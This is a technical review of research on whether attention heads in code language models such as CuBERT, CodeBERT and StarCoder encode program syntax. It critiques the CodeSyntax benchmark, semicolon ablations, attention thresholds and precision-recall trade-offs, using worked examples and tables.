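
| Source and target | Errors in Python | Errors in Java |
|---|---|---|
| `if` to its `else` | Nested or nearby `if` statements (34), other keywords in the body (11) | Nested or nearby `if` statements (42), other keywords in the body (4) |
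| `if` body to `else` body | Another token with the same name as the source (38) | The same (21), keywords or semicolons in the body (14) |
| `if` to its body | Space or tab (32), newline or colon (15) | Curly bracket (27), `return` (19) |
| `for` to its body | Space or tab (46) | Curly bracket (29) |
| Variable to assigned value | `=` (22), a token before it (16) | A token before `=` (30), `=` (5) |
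| `while` condition to body | A token in the condition (48) | The same (36) |
| Function to its arguments | Round bracket (45) | Round bracket (37), another token with the same name as the function (10) |

Calls give the clearest evidence of frequent-token bias. CuBERT's best head misses the argument in 40.7 per cent of Python calls, and in 45 of the 50 misses sampled it gave most weight to a bracket. If the sample is typical, the head gives most weight to the argument in about 59 of every 100 calls, to a bracket in about 37, and to another token in the function in about 4.

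Brackets, colons, newlines and indentation account for only 138 of the 350 sampled Python errors, and brackets for only 93 of the 350 in Java. (A few more brackets are probably among the tokens before `=`, as in the `d["_text"]` example, where the head chose the square bracket.) Keywords account for some of the others. But when a `while` condition should point to the loop's body, the head usually picks a token inside the condition, and when one block should point to another, it often picks a repeat of the source token. These errors suggest a bias toward nearby or identical tokens. The proportions apply only to the sample, since the researchers took 50 errors from each relation however common it was.

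The failures on `if` and `else` mostly involve nesting. In one of the paper's Java examples, the body of an `if` statement begins with a second `if`:

```java
if (error.addThrowable(ex)) {
    if ...
} else {
    ...
```

The first `if` should point to `else`, but the head gives the most weight to the inner `if`. In a Python example, it makes the same mistake with a `while` inside the body. The head seems to match the outer `if` to a nearby control-flow keyword, which works when the body contains no such keyword. To handle nesting, a model has to track which blocks have opened and closed, and this head's weights show little sign of such tracking.

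### How far the design affects the result

Some of these errors are near misses. A Python `for` loop has a newline and indentation between the colon and the first word of the body, and the tokenizer treats the indentation as a token. In Shen and colleagues' example, the correct answer is `ret`, but the head selected the blank space just before it. Under the first-token score, this error counts the same as selecting a token at the other end of the function.

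This can change which method looks better. CuBERT's best head chooses the first token of a `for` body in 30.4 per cent of loops. At the rate in the error sample, it chooses a space or tab in about another 64 per cent. If most of those are the indentation that opens the body, as in the printed example, the head's choice is within one token of the right place in up to 94 per cent of loops. The best offset finds the exact place in a third of loops. Counting the indentation as correct might raise that score too, but would probably still put the head far ahead.

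For calls, counting brackets as correct would raise the scores of both CuBERT and the fixed-offset baseline. CuBERT would rise to about 96 per cent, but an offset of 1 always lands on the opening bracket, so the model would at best match the baseline. The effect of counting delimiters therefore depends on whether the delimiter is a fixed distance from the source, as in a call, or marks the start of a block whose distance varies.

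Another weakness is that the researchers picked the best head for each relation using the same test data on which they reported its score, and they chose the offsets the same way. Luck therefore raises both sets of scores, and the effect is large where examples are few. Suppose that each of 384 heads, the number in CuBERT, independently had a 10 per cent chance of being right on each of 15 examples. The chance that at least one head got five or more right, and so scored at least 33 per cent, would be about 99 per cent. CodeSyntax has a separate validation set, and choosing the heads and offsets on that set before scoring them on the test set would have removed the problem.

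Chance can hardly explain a gap of more than 30 points on common relations such as calls and assignments. It affects the averages more, because they give rare relations the same weight as common ones. CodeSyntax contains only 45 examples of the link from Java's `do` to its body, yet this relation accounts for almost two of the 13 points by which CuBERT trails the offset baseline.

CuBERT's deficit would grow from 4.4 points to about 11 if each Python type, excluding the catch-all type, were weighted by its number of examples in the whole dataset. This is because CuBERT does badly on calls and assignments, which are far more common than `if` statements with an `else`.

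A model with random weights would have been a useful extra baseline, because it shows how well the best of several hundred untrained heads can do. Htut and colleagues included one for English, and its best heads scored between 11 and 23 per cent on the relations they list. Without this baseline for code, it is hard to know how much of a score such as 16.2 or 20.6 comes from training.

The direction of the test may also matter. CodeSyntax checks only whether the source gives its largest weight to the target. In English, Clark and colleagues tested both directions and got better results when the dependent word attended to the word it depends on, in all but one of the relations they list. They suggest this is because each word depends on exactly one other, while a single word may have several dependents. Code has a similar asymmetry, since an argument belongs to one call but a call may have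 several arguments. A head that reliably linked arguments back to their functions could still do badly on CodeSyntax.

### Evidence from trained classifiers

Shen and colleagues judged each head separately by its largest attention weights, without training anything on the syntax relations. This is a strict test of single heads, but it can miss information that the model spreads over several heads or stores in its token vectors.

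The best single head in BERT found the right word for 34.5 per cent of all syntax relations in English, little better than the 26.3 per cent for always choosing the next word. Clark and colleagues then trained a small classifier to combine the weights of all 144 heads with some information about the words themselves, and it reached 77 per cent.

In *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on token vectors from code models instead of on attention weights. They tested four smaller models (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5) and three larger ones (StarCoder, CodeLlama and CodeT5+), leaving each model unchanged. Given the vectors for two pieces of a program, the classifier predicted whether both belonged to the same small branch of the syntax tree. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers for the smaller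 models scored above 0.7 in several layers and did best in the second to fourth of the twelve layers. The larger models did best in their fourth and fifth layers and had no clear advantage over the smaller ones.

These results make it likely that CodeBERT has the information CodeSyntax tests for, but they do not show that the model uses it. The task is also easier in one respect, because pieces of the same branch tend to be close together and a classifier could get many answers right from position alone. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) object more broadly, in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, that code is so regular that classifiers can score well without revealing much about how well a model understands it.

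Evidence from attention itself is also mixed. *What Do They Capture?* (2022) reports that syntax trees built from the attention weights of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT match the real trees better than those built from the token vectors or by simple baselines.

### Later work and larger models

Later researchers have made little use of CodeSyntax. Sharma and colleagues tried it in 2025 for a different purpose, grouping the token vectors of three code models by shared meaning. They used another collection for their main results, partly because the functions in CodeSyntax used unfamiliar libraries and inconsistent names, which made trends harder to see. They also had to drop the most frequent tokens, such as `int`, `{` and `;`, because these formed large groups that revealed little.

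None of this work repeats the head-by-head test, so the published CodeSyntax scores are all for models from 2019 and 2020. Size alone may not raise the scores. Anand and colleagues found that larger models and models fine-tuned for particular tasks encoded less of a program's syntax, though they used a different measure.

Ma and colleagues examined attention in larger decoders, using relations that concern how a program runs. They counted the heads that gave significantly more weight to related tokens than to unrelated ones. In both Java and C/C++, none of StarCoder's 1,920 heads did this for control dependence, which links a condition to the statements that run only if it holds. For data dependence, which links a value to the code that uses it, 1,253 heads did so in Java and 1,892 in C/C++. It is unlikely that almost every head specializes in data dependence, so the measure probably reflects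 something more general. The researchers also used only 100 randomly chosen inputs for the larger models.

A newer approach measures how heads change the model's output rather than where they attend. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) examines how a model chooses the right number of closing brackets. It calculated how much each head raised the score of the correct token over a wrong alternative, and found that a few heads accounted for most of this effect. The two that contributed most when the answer was two closing brackets had similar attention patterns but different functions. A test based only on the largest weights, as in CodeSyntax, would barely distinguish two such heads.

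CodeSyntax would have to be changed to test a current decoder. Its baselines search only forwards, from a source to a later target in the function, but a decoder's heads cannot attend to later tokens. Each relation could be reversed, but that would also change which tokens compete with the correct one for attention. In `isBug(error);`, a head at the argument could still attend to the opening bracket, but not to the closing bracket or the semicolon.

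## Removing semicolons and newlines from the test

CuBERT's best heads beat the baselines at finding the last token of a Java target, but only when semicolons count as answers. Shen and colleagues found this through token ablation, rescoring the heads on altered versions of CodeSyntax. They had noticed that CuBERT and CodeBERT scored better on Java because many targets include a semicolon, which the heads often attend to. Attention to a common token can therefore raise a syntax score. It cannot explain why the heads score so badly on first tokens, because a semicolon never begins a target.

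### How the semicolon test works

The researchers took semicolons out of the targets, so `return x;` became `return x` and its last token changed from the semicolon to `x`. At the same time, they barred the models from choosing a semicolon anywhere in the function. Without this restriction, a head whose first choice was a semicolon would have been marked wrong, even if its next choice was right.

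Shen and colleagues do not say how they excluded semicolons. They may have skipped them when ranking the tokens by weight, or set their attention scores to minus infinity before softmax. For a single head, both methods rank the remaining tokens the same way, because masking raises all their weights by the same factor. The choice matters more if the mask applies in every layer, because later layers would then receive different token vectors. Deleting the semicolons from the program would also change the input, and the model would have to process invalid Java. The researchers mention semicolons "in the input code" that the models could not attend to, which suggests that the program stayed intact.

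### A worked example

Take the statement `if (ready) start();` and the relation from `if` to its body, `start();`. Suppose that one head gives out these invented weights from `if`:

| Token | `if` | `(` | `ready` | `)` | `start` | `(` | `)` | `;` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

The head's top choice is the semicolon. With semicolons barred, its top choice is `start`. The ablation affects the three scores differently:

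| Score | Original target | Original choice, `;` | New target | New choice, `start` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | `start` | Wrong | `start` | Right |
| Last token | `;` | Right | `)` | Wrong |
| Any token | `start();` | Right | `start()` | Right |

When the head attends most to a semicolon, that counts as a hit on the last-token score and a miss on the first-token score. Excluding semicolons removes the hit, and it could turn the miss into a hit because the head's next most-attended token is scored instead.

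Excluding semicolons can also improve a head's score on targets that don't include one. Suppose another head should link `if` to the condition `ready`, but gives 0.40 of its attention to the semicolon and 0.25 to `ready`. The head fails the original test but passes once semicolons are excluded, although its target is the same.

The overall change in a score can hide offsetting gains and losses. Suppose a head is tested on 100 relations, and choosing semicolons makes it right on 40 and wrong on 20. With semicolons excluded, its next choice is right on 10 of the 40 and 8 of the 20. It loses 30 points and gains 8, but the published score would show only a fall of 22.

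### The result for Java

Shen and colleagues plot the last-token scores without listing the values. They describe CuBERT as substantially ahead of the baselines when semicolons are included and below them when semicolons are removed.

The varying distance to the semicolon helps to explain this. The semicolon comes seven tokens after `if` in `if (ready) start();` and twelve tokens after it in `if (queue.isEmpty()) stop(now);`. A head that attends at a fixed offset can't find both, but a head that favours the next semicolon can. After the ablation, the last token of a target may be a bracket, a name or a number, so the head can no longer find it by favouring one particular token.

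The offset baseline should lose much less. A target that used to end in a semicolon now ends one token earlier, so an offset one token shorter finds the same cases. In the two `if` statements, the distances become six and eleven.

The original test also had no baseline that could pick the next semicolon. The keyword baseline could pick the next `if` or `for`, but semicolons are not keywords. Picking the next semicolon would find the last token in both `if` statements without any knowledge of syntax, but it would fail on a body of several statements, where the next semicolon ends only the first. Without such a baseline, CuBERT's lead shows that its heads can find semicolons at varying distances, but not that they recognize where a body ends.

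The description also leaves out how the baselines treated semicolons after the ablation. If an offset could still land on a semicolon, the baseline could waste a prediction on it, while the model could not. That would have favoured CuBERT, which still fell behind.

### Newlines and the any-token score

The researchers did the opposite with newlines. The original targets omit the newline after a statement, so they made versions of the Python and Java tests that include it. They don't mention any rule against choosing newlines in either version, so this experiment seems to change only the targets.

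In Python, a newline usually ends a statement, as a semicolon does in Java. When the test includes these tokens, many targets have the same last token, whatever code comes before it. Shen and colleagues report that attention does very well on the last-token score because it can find semicolons and newlines.

Including newlines cannot lower the any-token score, because every token that counted before still counts. The same is true of the offset baseline, so a higher score for the heads would not mean that they had gained on it. Removing semicolons could raise or lower the score, because some correct choices no longer count while some wrong ones get another chance to be right.

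The original scores give a rough idea of how much semicolons contribute to the any-token results. CuBERT's average rises by 32.4 points between the first-token and any-token scores in Java. In Python, where programmers rarely write semicolons, it still rises by 25.1 points. The pattern is similar for individual relations, as these scores for CuBERT's best heads show:

| Source and target | Python, first token | Python, any token | Java, first token | Java, any token |
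|---|---|---|---|---|
| `for` to its body | 30.4 | 93.2 | 16.1 | 90.3 |
| `while` to its body | 22.1 | 95.6 | 13.2 | 91.4 |
| `if` to its body | 31.5 | 77.0 | 48.8 | 79.6 |

Semicolons are therefore probably not the main reason for the rise in Java. Newlines may play some part in Python, because a multi-line body contains newlines even when the target leaves out the final one. But Shen and colleagues also report large gains on targets that normally contain neither token, such as the condition of a Java `while`.

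### Why first-token scores need a separate check

According to Shen and colleagues, the first-token results are "not affected at all", because semicolons and newlines never begin a target. Removing semicolons from the answer key therefore cannot change the first-token scores, on which CuBERT trails the offset baseline. This means that semicolons in the answer key do not cause the models' main failure on CodeSyntax.

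Barring the models from choosing semicolons, by contrast, could raise the first-token score, as in the worked example. In one of the researchers' own examples, `this.defaultProcessor = processor;`, the head should link the variable to `processor`, but it chooses the semicolon. With semicolons barred, its next choice might be right. The first-token scores would stay the same only if the researchers did not exclude semicolons when calculating them, or if the gains and losses from other choices never appeared in the best heads' scores.

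The error sample limits how much this could matter. The researchers sorted 350 of CuBERT's Java errors into categories, and 87 of these errors are in categories that could plausibly include semicolons. Most of the 87 are simply labelled "other". Suppose that all of them were semicolons and that the head's next choice was always right. If the sample is typical, CuBERT's best heads would then score as follows:

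| Source and target in Java | CuBERT, published | CuBERT, at most | Offset baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function to its arguments | 63.6 | 66 | 98.7 |
| Variable to assigned value | 35.3 | 55 | 68.7 |
| `while` condition to body | 9.4 | 35 | 42.7 |
| `for` to its body | 16.1 | 51 | 36.0 |

Even on these generous assumptions, semicolons cannot explain the failures on calls and assignments, two of the most common relations. They could make a real difference on `for` loops, where 21 of the 50 sampled errors are in the "other" category. The estimate also ignores that a different head might do better once semicolons are excluded.

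### Frequency, position and role

Shen and colleagues conclude from the ablation that heads are better at identifying frequent tokens. Semicolons are frequent in Java, but they also come at the end of a statement and mark a grammatical boundary. In `queue.add(item);`, the dot, the brackets and the semicolon are all common in Java, but only the semicolon ends the statement. A head that attends to it may be responding to its frequency, its position or its grammatical role. The ablation removes all three at once, so its results don't show which one matters.

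The Java version with newlines might have helped show whether heads can find tokens that have no formal role in the grammar. Newlines have no such role in Java outside a few special cases such as comments, but programmers usually put one after each statement. Even if heads found these newlines as easily as semicolons, it would still be unclear whether they were responding to frequency or to position. The researchers do not discuss the comparison.

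Frequency and role can overlap closely, as a study of a different model shows. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a small language model into simple components. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and was trained to predict text from a large public collection. One component of its keys responds to brackets, punctuation and newlines. This component contributes significantly to the attention that most heads in its layer give to earlier full stops, commas and newlines. One head can attend to these tokens over long distances, while others attend to them only over short ones.

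Bushnaq and colleagues interpret this component as a detector of syntax boundaries. They suggest that information about the last boundary could help the model close a bracket or tell whether a word is inside a quotation. The component matters on only 16 per cent of tokens, but these include "the" and "and", which are among the most common words in English and do not end a phrase. The boundary interpretation fits most of the tokens it responds to, but the study did not compare boundary tokens with equally common tokens of other kinds.

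### Experiments that could separate the causes

The simplest improvement would be to test each change separately. If researchers removed semicolons from the targets but still let the heads choose them, any fall in the last-token score would come from the change in targets. Barring the heads from choosing semicolons as a second step would then show how many more correct choices they make without them. In the worked example, the head loses its last-token point when only the targets change, and its first-token score stays at zero. When the only change is to bar semicolons, the head gains the first-token point but can no longer choose the last-token target. That test is therefore informative only for the other scores and for targets that do not end in a semicolon.

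To test whether attention depends on a token's frequency, researchers could replace every semicolon with a rare symbol that ends statements in the same places. If the heads attended to the new symbol just as much, their attention could not depend on the model having seen that token often. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* to test whether models follow unfamiliar rules. They replaced the operators and keywords of a small C-like language with letters from the rarely used Caucasian Albanian script, and gave the models rules defining the new symbols. Their list of replaced symbols does not include the semicolon, and they measured the models' answers, not their attention.

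The replacement also raised the median length of their human-written programs from 81 to 142 tokens, because a tokenizer tends to split rare symbols into several pieces. An attention study would then have to add or average the weights on those pieces, which could itself change the ranking. If attention to the new symbol fell, it would also be hard to tell whether the cause was the symbol's rarity or the model's failure to recognize it as the end of a statement.

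Python makes it possible to avoid much of this because its statements can end with a semicolon, as in `start();`, but rarely do. Adding semicolons after simple statements would give CuBERT's Python model valid code with an uncommon terminator that is still a single token. The newline would remain next to the semicolon, so the test would have to compare attention to both.

Researchers could also change the symbol without making it rare. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) includes such a check, using classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal vectors whether two words rhymed. The classifiers did about equally well whether a slash, a comma or a dot separated the words. At 60 per cent of BERT's depth, their accuracy was 77.5 per cent with a slash, 77.8 with a comma and 80.8 with a dot, compared with 70.9 with no separator, so the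 presence of a separator mattered more than the choice of symbol. However, all three symbols are common, so the check does not isolate the effect of frequency. It also did not measure attention.

A frequency-matched test would instead compare tokens that are equally common but have different roles. In Java, researchers could choose semicolons and dots from functions where the two occur equally often, and compare only pairs at the same distance from the source token. They would also need to match how often the model had seen each token in training. If semicolons still received more attention, that would suggest their role as boundaries matters, while equal attention would favour frequency as the explanation. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a test of English syntax, shows why it is useful to group examples by frequency. Scores on it fall sharply from frequent to rare words, and each frequency group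 has enough sentence pairs to keep the standard error below 0.02. A code version would need similarly large groups for each combination of token, distance and syntactic role.

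## How thresholds and the choice of head change the findings

Some researchers treat a head's attention map, its full table of weights, as a graph in which a strong weight links two tokens, and compare it with a graph of the program. These studies have reached almost opposite conclusions. *What Do They Capture?* reports that attention aligns strongly with syntax, while Anand and colleagues found most syntax relations missing. Much of the difference comes from how strong a weight had to be to count as a link and which heads the researchers selected.

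### The agreement score

*What Do They Capture?* counts two tokens as related if they have the same parent in the syntax tree. Its tree keeps every token, including brackets and commas. In the Python loop `for x in items:`, for example, `for` and `in` share a parent. The agreement score is the proportion of a head's strong weights that link related tokens:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\sum_{C}\sum_{i,j} \mathbf{1}\left[\alpha_{ij} > \theta\right] \cdot f(i,j)}{\sum_{C}\sum_{i,j} \mathbf{1}\left[\alpha_{ij} > \theta\right]}$$

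Here $\theta$ is the cut-off, and $f(i,j)$ is 1 if tokens $i$ and $j$ are related and 0 otherwise. The other symbols keep their earlier meanings. If 500 of a head's weights exceed the cut-off and 300 of those link related tokens, the head scores 60 per cent. Unlike the CAT-score, this score does not fall when a head misses related pairs. Saad and Sharma later applied the score to the size of each token's contribution instead of its attention weight.

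The researchers tested CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on Python, Java and PHP, using 5,000 code samples from CodeSearchNet, which both models had trained on. They set the cut-off at 0.3, following a study of protein models, and left the effect of other values to future work. They ignored heads with fewer than 100 weights above the cut-off. The best head in CodeBERT, in layer 11, scored 67.25 per cent, and the best in GraphCodeBERT, in layer 12, scored 59 per cent. They concluded that attention aligns strongly with the syntax tree, especially in the deeper layers.

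A head could score well just by attending to a fixed position. To guard against this, the researchers did not count neighbouring tokens as related, and they measured how much the attention weights at each position varied from program to program. The weights of CodeBERT's best head varied a lot, so it was responding to the content of the code. The researchers measured this variation only over the first ten tokens of each program.

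The researchers report no baseline for the score, such as how often two random tokens share a parent or how well an offset rule would do. In an argument list such as `(a, b, c)`, a rule that picks the token two places ahead always picks a related token until it runs past the closing bracket. The published figures are also the best results among 144 heads, so they are weak evidence of how a typical head scores.

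The researchers needed no cut-off to build syntax trees from attention weights. They compared the rows of weights for each pair of neighbouring tokens, split the program where the rows differed most, and repeated this within each part until they had a tree. CodeBERT's attention scored 45.4 out of 100, where 100 is a perfect match with the real trees, compared with 26.4 for the best simple rule, which always branches to the right. CodeBERT's score is again the best of several layers and distance measures, but the gap is large.

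### How much a cut-off removes

Anand and colleagues examined attention on 3,000 Python programs and found that a cut-off of 0.3 discards more than 99.5 per cent of the values. Most of that loss is unavoidable, because a token can give more than 0.3 to at most three tokens. In a program of 300 tokens, the cut-off must discard at least 99 per cent of the weights, whatever the model has learned. Even a cut-off of 0.05 removes about 98 per cent of CodeBERT's values. (The breakdown is not equally reliable for every model, because the percentages given for PLBART, another small code model, do not add up to 100.)

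A cut-off can discard a much larger share of the values than of the attention. Suppose a token gives 0.4 of its attention to one token and splits the other 0.6 evenly among the remaining 299. A cut-off of 0.3 discards 299 of the 300 values but only 60 per cent of the attention.

The bigger problem is that a high cut-off excludes any head that spreads its weight over many related tokens. In a list of ten arguments, a head that gave each argument a weight of 0.1 would cover the whole list but have no links at a cut-off of 0.3.

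### Precision and recall

The agreement score is a form of precision, the share of a head's links that are correct. Recall is the share of the program's relations that the head finds. The two can differ widely in a statement such as `return f(a, b, c)`, which has nine tokens. The seven from the opening bracket to the closing one share a parent, so they form 21 related pairs. `return` and `f` have no related tokens, because each shares its parent only with a larger part of the tree.

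Suppose one head always gives nearly all its weight to the next token. Six of its eight links fall inside the argument list and are correct. Suppose that in a second head, each of the seven tokens in the list gives a weight of 0.13 to every token in the list, including itself, and 0.045 to each of the other two tokens, `return` and `f`. Each of those two gives 0.6 to itself and 0.05 to every other token.

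| Head and cut-off | Links | Correct links | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token, above 0.3 | 8 | 6 | 75% | 29% | 0.41 |
| Next token, above 0.05 | 8 | 6 | 75% | 29% | 0.41 |
| Whole list, above 0.3 | 0 | 0 | None | 0% | 0 |
| Whole list, above 0.05 | 21 | 21 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The F-score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high. At a threshold of 0.3, the next-token head does better than the other head, although it uses no information about syntax. The other head finds every relation when the threshold is 0.05.

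Anand and colleagues found the same problem in real models. With a cut-off of 0.3, the heads with the best precision mostly attended to the next token. This only partly undermines the results of *What Do They Capture?*, because that study did not count neighbours as related, so none of the next-token head's links in the example would be correct under its rule. But a head that is precise under that rule could still miss most relations.

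Anand and colleagues lowered the attention cut-off to 0.05 and judged heads by their F-score. The attention maps then recovered about 30 to 40 per cent of the syntax relations and about half of the data-flow relations.

In programs of fewer than 20 tokens, high recall may mean little, because even an equal spread puts every weight above 0.05.

### Links between keywords and identifiers

To find out which relations were missing, Anand and colleagues divided the tokens into identifiers and "syntactic tokens" (keywords, operators and delimiters). They compared attention maps with program graphs using graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other. When both graphs contain the same tokens, this is the total number of missing and extra links.

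In `return f(a, b, c)`, six of the 21 related pairs join two delimiters, three join two identifiers, and the other 12 join a delimiter to an identifier. Suppose an attention map links eight of the nine same-type pairs, four of the 12 mixed pairs, and no others. If the program graph links only the same-type pairs, the map is missing one link and has four extra, so the distance is 5. If the graph links all 21 pairs, the map is missing nine links and has none extra, so the distance is 9.

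The researchers' main conclusion was that the models fail to encode relations between syntactic tokens and identifiers. The attention maps contained links within each group, but their distance from the program graph rose when the graph also included links between the two groups.

A rise in the distance is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. The distance rises by one for each added link that the map lacks and falls by one for each that it contains, because that link no longer counts as extra. If the map above had contained seven of the 12 links between the groups, the distance would have fallen from 8 to 6. A rise therefore shows that the map lacks more than half of the added links, though it may still contain many.

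Which links are missing also matters. All 12 in the example join an argument to a bracket or comma, and a model could process the call correctly without them. A link from `if` to the variable it tests is more important, but a total over all links counts both kinds equally.

Anand and colleagues also tested the models' token vectors, which still separated keyword-identifier pairs that share a parent in the syntax tree fairly well from other pairs. The models therefore contain some information about these relations even where the attention map has no link.

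### Graphs and comparisons without a cut-off

Another way to avoid a cut-off is to keep only the strongest links that connect the whole program. Zhang, Li and Jin (2022), in *What does Transformer learn about source code?*, took the largest weight that any head in CodeBERT's last layer gave each pair of tokens. They used these weights to build a maximum spanning tree, which joins all the tokens with the greatest total weight and no loops. In the trees for 1,000 Python functions, they found nine links between `def` and `return` with the original model and 122 after fine-tuning it to describe code.

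This count covers only one kind of link, although it seems to conflict with Anand and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models encode relations less well. Even after fine-tuning, at most 122 of the 1,000 functions had such a link. The other links that Zhang and colleagues highlight mostly join identifiers, such as the definition of a variable and its later use, or two occurrences of `self`. These all fall within one of Anand and colleagues' two groups, which is consistent with the gap between the groups.

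A spanning tree always has one link fewer than the number of tokens, even if every weight is close to the average, so it can show which pairs are strongest but not whether any of them is strong. *CodeTD* (2026) also uses the weights themselves, measuring how strongly generated code connects to the prompt in an attention graph and treating weak connections as a sign of faulty code.

The head counts in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* need no cut-off either. An early version of that study, *Is Self-Attention Powerful to Learn Code Syntax and Semantics?* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), excluded repeats of the same variable name from the related tokens, so a head could not qualify just by matching names. The revised study also tests control flow, which links a statement to those that can run directly after it. The table gives the number of heads that significantly favour each relation.

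| Model | All heads | Control flow, Java and C/C++ | Data dependence, Java and C/C++ | Control dependence, Java and C/C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 144 | 129 and 141 | 133 and 115 | 65 and 93 |
| UniXcoder | 144 | 99 and 82 | 23 and 58 | 50 and 44 |
| CodeT5+, encoder | 384 | 315 and 319 | 247 and 208 | 199 and 252 |
| CodeT5+, decoder | 384 | 371 and 340 | 318 and 146 | 0 and 0 |

Proximity must first be ruled out as an explanation for the high control-flow counts. A statement that runs directly after another usually stands next to it in the text, so any head that favours nearby tokens could qualify. The test has no offset baseline to separate distance from control flow. It also adds up attention weights, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give the longer statement more total weight.

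Of the 65 heads in CodeBERT that favour control dependence in Java, 63 also favour it in C/C++. About 42 would overlap if the two sets of heads were unrelated. No decoder heads favour this relation. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because encoders represent the structure of the whole input, while decoders mainly represent what is useful for predicting the next token, but they did not test this explanation.

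### Why the results can all be true

The studies measure different properties of the same weights. A head in CodeBERT can place two-thirds of its strong weights on related tokens and still miss most of the related pairs. A head can also give more weight to related code without any weight being strong enough to form a link. Suppose a head gives 0.02 to each of five tokens in a related statement and 0.01 to each of five tokens in an unrelated one. If this difference held across thousands of programs, it would be statistically significant, and the head would count in Ma and colleagues' test. But none of the weights reaches 0.05, so Anand and colleagues' graph would be empty.

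The agreement score is also compatible with the poor results on CodeSyntax. Shen and colleagues required a head to pick one particular target, while the agreement score accepts any related token. In `f(a, b, c)`, the token `a` has six related tokens, four of which are brackets or commas, so a weight of 0.5 from `a` to the closing bracket counts as agreement with the syntax tree. A preference for brackets can therefore raise the agreement score and cause errors on CodeSyntax.

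### From missing links to program flow

Anand and colleagues infer from the missing links that code models have a weak understanding of program flow. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of chatbots that help programmers analyse code, cites this inference as a reason to expect models of any size to struggle to write queries about a program's structure. For example, a query might have to connect the name `foo` to the parameters of the method with that name.

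The inference assumes that a model needs a direct attention link to relate two tokens. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, tested a case where the model does not need one. They trained a small decoder with 37.8 million parameters on 17-line programs of assignments such as `k=2`, `j=k` and `w=j`. The last line named a variable, and the model gave its value correctly more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

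To trace the value, the researchers ran each program again with a different starting number. They copied the model's vectors from this second run into the first, one position and layer at a time, and checked whether the answer changed to the new number. In most cases, heads in layers 6 to 9 moved the number along the chain of assignments, and heads in layer 11 then moved it to the final position. The model could therefore connect `w` to `2` without any head linking them directly.

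The vector for a token also contained information about other tokens. In `k=2`, the vector at `2` contained the name `k` as well as the number. Replacing only the part that encoded the name had the predicted effect on the answer in 87 per cent of cases. A head that attends to `2` can therefore receive information about `k` without attending to `k`.

A direct link can indicate a cruder method. When the answer was on the first line, the model often sent the number straight to the colon at the end of the program, after only one layer. The model learned this shortcut early in training, when it got only 56 per cent of programs right.

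These programs contain no keywords, conditions or loops, so the experiment cannot show that larger models relay the relations Anand and colleagues found missing. But there is some evidence of relays in real code models. *Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) examines how three of them choose between writing a solution and leaving a placeholder comment. Blocking the 16 heads that attended most to a neighbouring function removed 28 to 58 per cent of the influence that function had through copying, while blocking random sets of 16 removed at most 4 per cent. Blocking only the top eight removed 19 to 26 per cent. Part of the influence then passed through three other heads that attend to the task description, so their attention maps would not show where the information came from.

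*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes a similar division of work between layers. In some models that track a changing state, the strongest attention links form a rough tree, with each layer attending further back than the one before. A graph of any single layer would show only part of this tree.

In the first version of their study, Ma and colleagues trained a classifier on CodeBERT's vectors to name each token's role in the syntax tree, including whether a bracket encloses the arguments of a call or an expression. It was right for 85 per cent of Java tokens, compared with 67 per cent when CodeBERT had random weights. A bracket looks the same in both roles, so the classifier needs information about the surrounding code to tell them apart. The published accuracy covers all tokens, though, and brackets alone may be harder to classify.

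Larger and fine-tuned models scored lower in Anand and colleagues' tests, which is a further problem for the inference. Larger models are generally better at programming, and fine-tuning is meant to improve performance on a task. If understanding program flow required these links, the scores should rise with coding ability. One possible explanation is that larger models divide the relations among more heads, so the best single head covers fewer of them even when the model as a whole covers more.

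The models of that period may still have been weak at program flow. In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) tested ten models by their outputs, not their attention, and found that the models lacked understanding of both control flow and data flow. In Anand and colleagues' study, attention maps recovered data flow best, so the weaknesses in the models' answers did not closely match the links missing from their attention.

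## Why heads attend to delimiters and keywords

Heads may attend to delimiters and keywords for three reasons. First, a head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token suits its query, and a delimiter may be a harmless place to put the spare weight. Second, delimiters carry useful information about where parts of a text begin and end. Third, a query can match a fixed token such as `else` or `)` more easily than a name that changes from program to program. A single head can do different things on different tokens, so evidence for one explanation does not rule out the others.

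### Spare attention

If a head links function names to their arguments, its weights must still sum to 1 on a token such as `return`, which has no arguments. If those weights fell on ordinary tokens, the head would mix irrelevant information into the vector for `return`. Training can avoid this by directing the weight to a token whose value vector is close to zero. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes the sum-to-1 constraint as a widely discussed explanation of attention sinks.

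In 2019, Clark and colleagues suggested that BERT's attention to the special marker between texts works as a "no-op", an instruction that does nothing. For example, one of BERT's heads links direct objects to their verbs and picks the right verb 86.8 per cent of the time. For words other than nouns, which are rarely objects, the head attends mostly to the marker.

The researchers also considered whether the marker collects information about the whole passage for other heads to use. If it did, it should attend broadly to the passage, but it gave more than 90 per cent of its attention to itself and the other marker. They then calculated how much BERT's training error would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 on, where attention to the marker becomes high, changing that attention had very little effect.

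This evidence covers only the marker. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the deepest layers attend heavily to full stops and commas, but they did not show that this attention is also a no-op. They suggested only that BERT might treat these tokens and the markers differently from others because the markers appear in every input and full stops and commas are the most common tokens other than "the".

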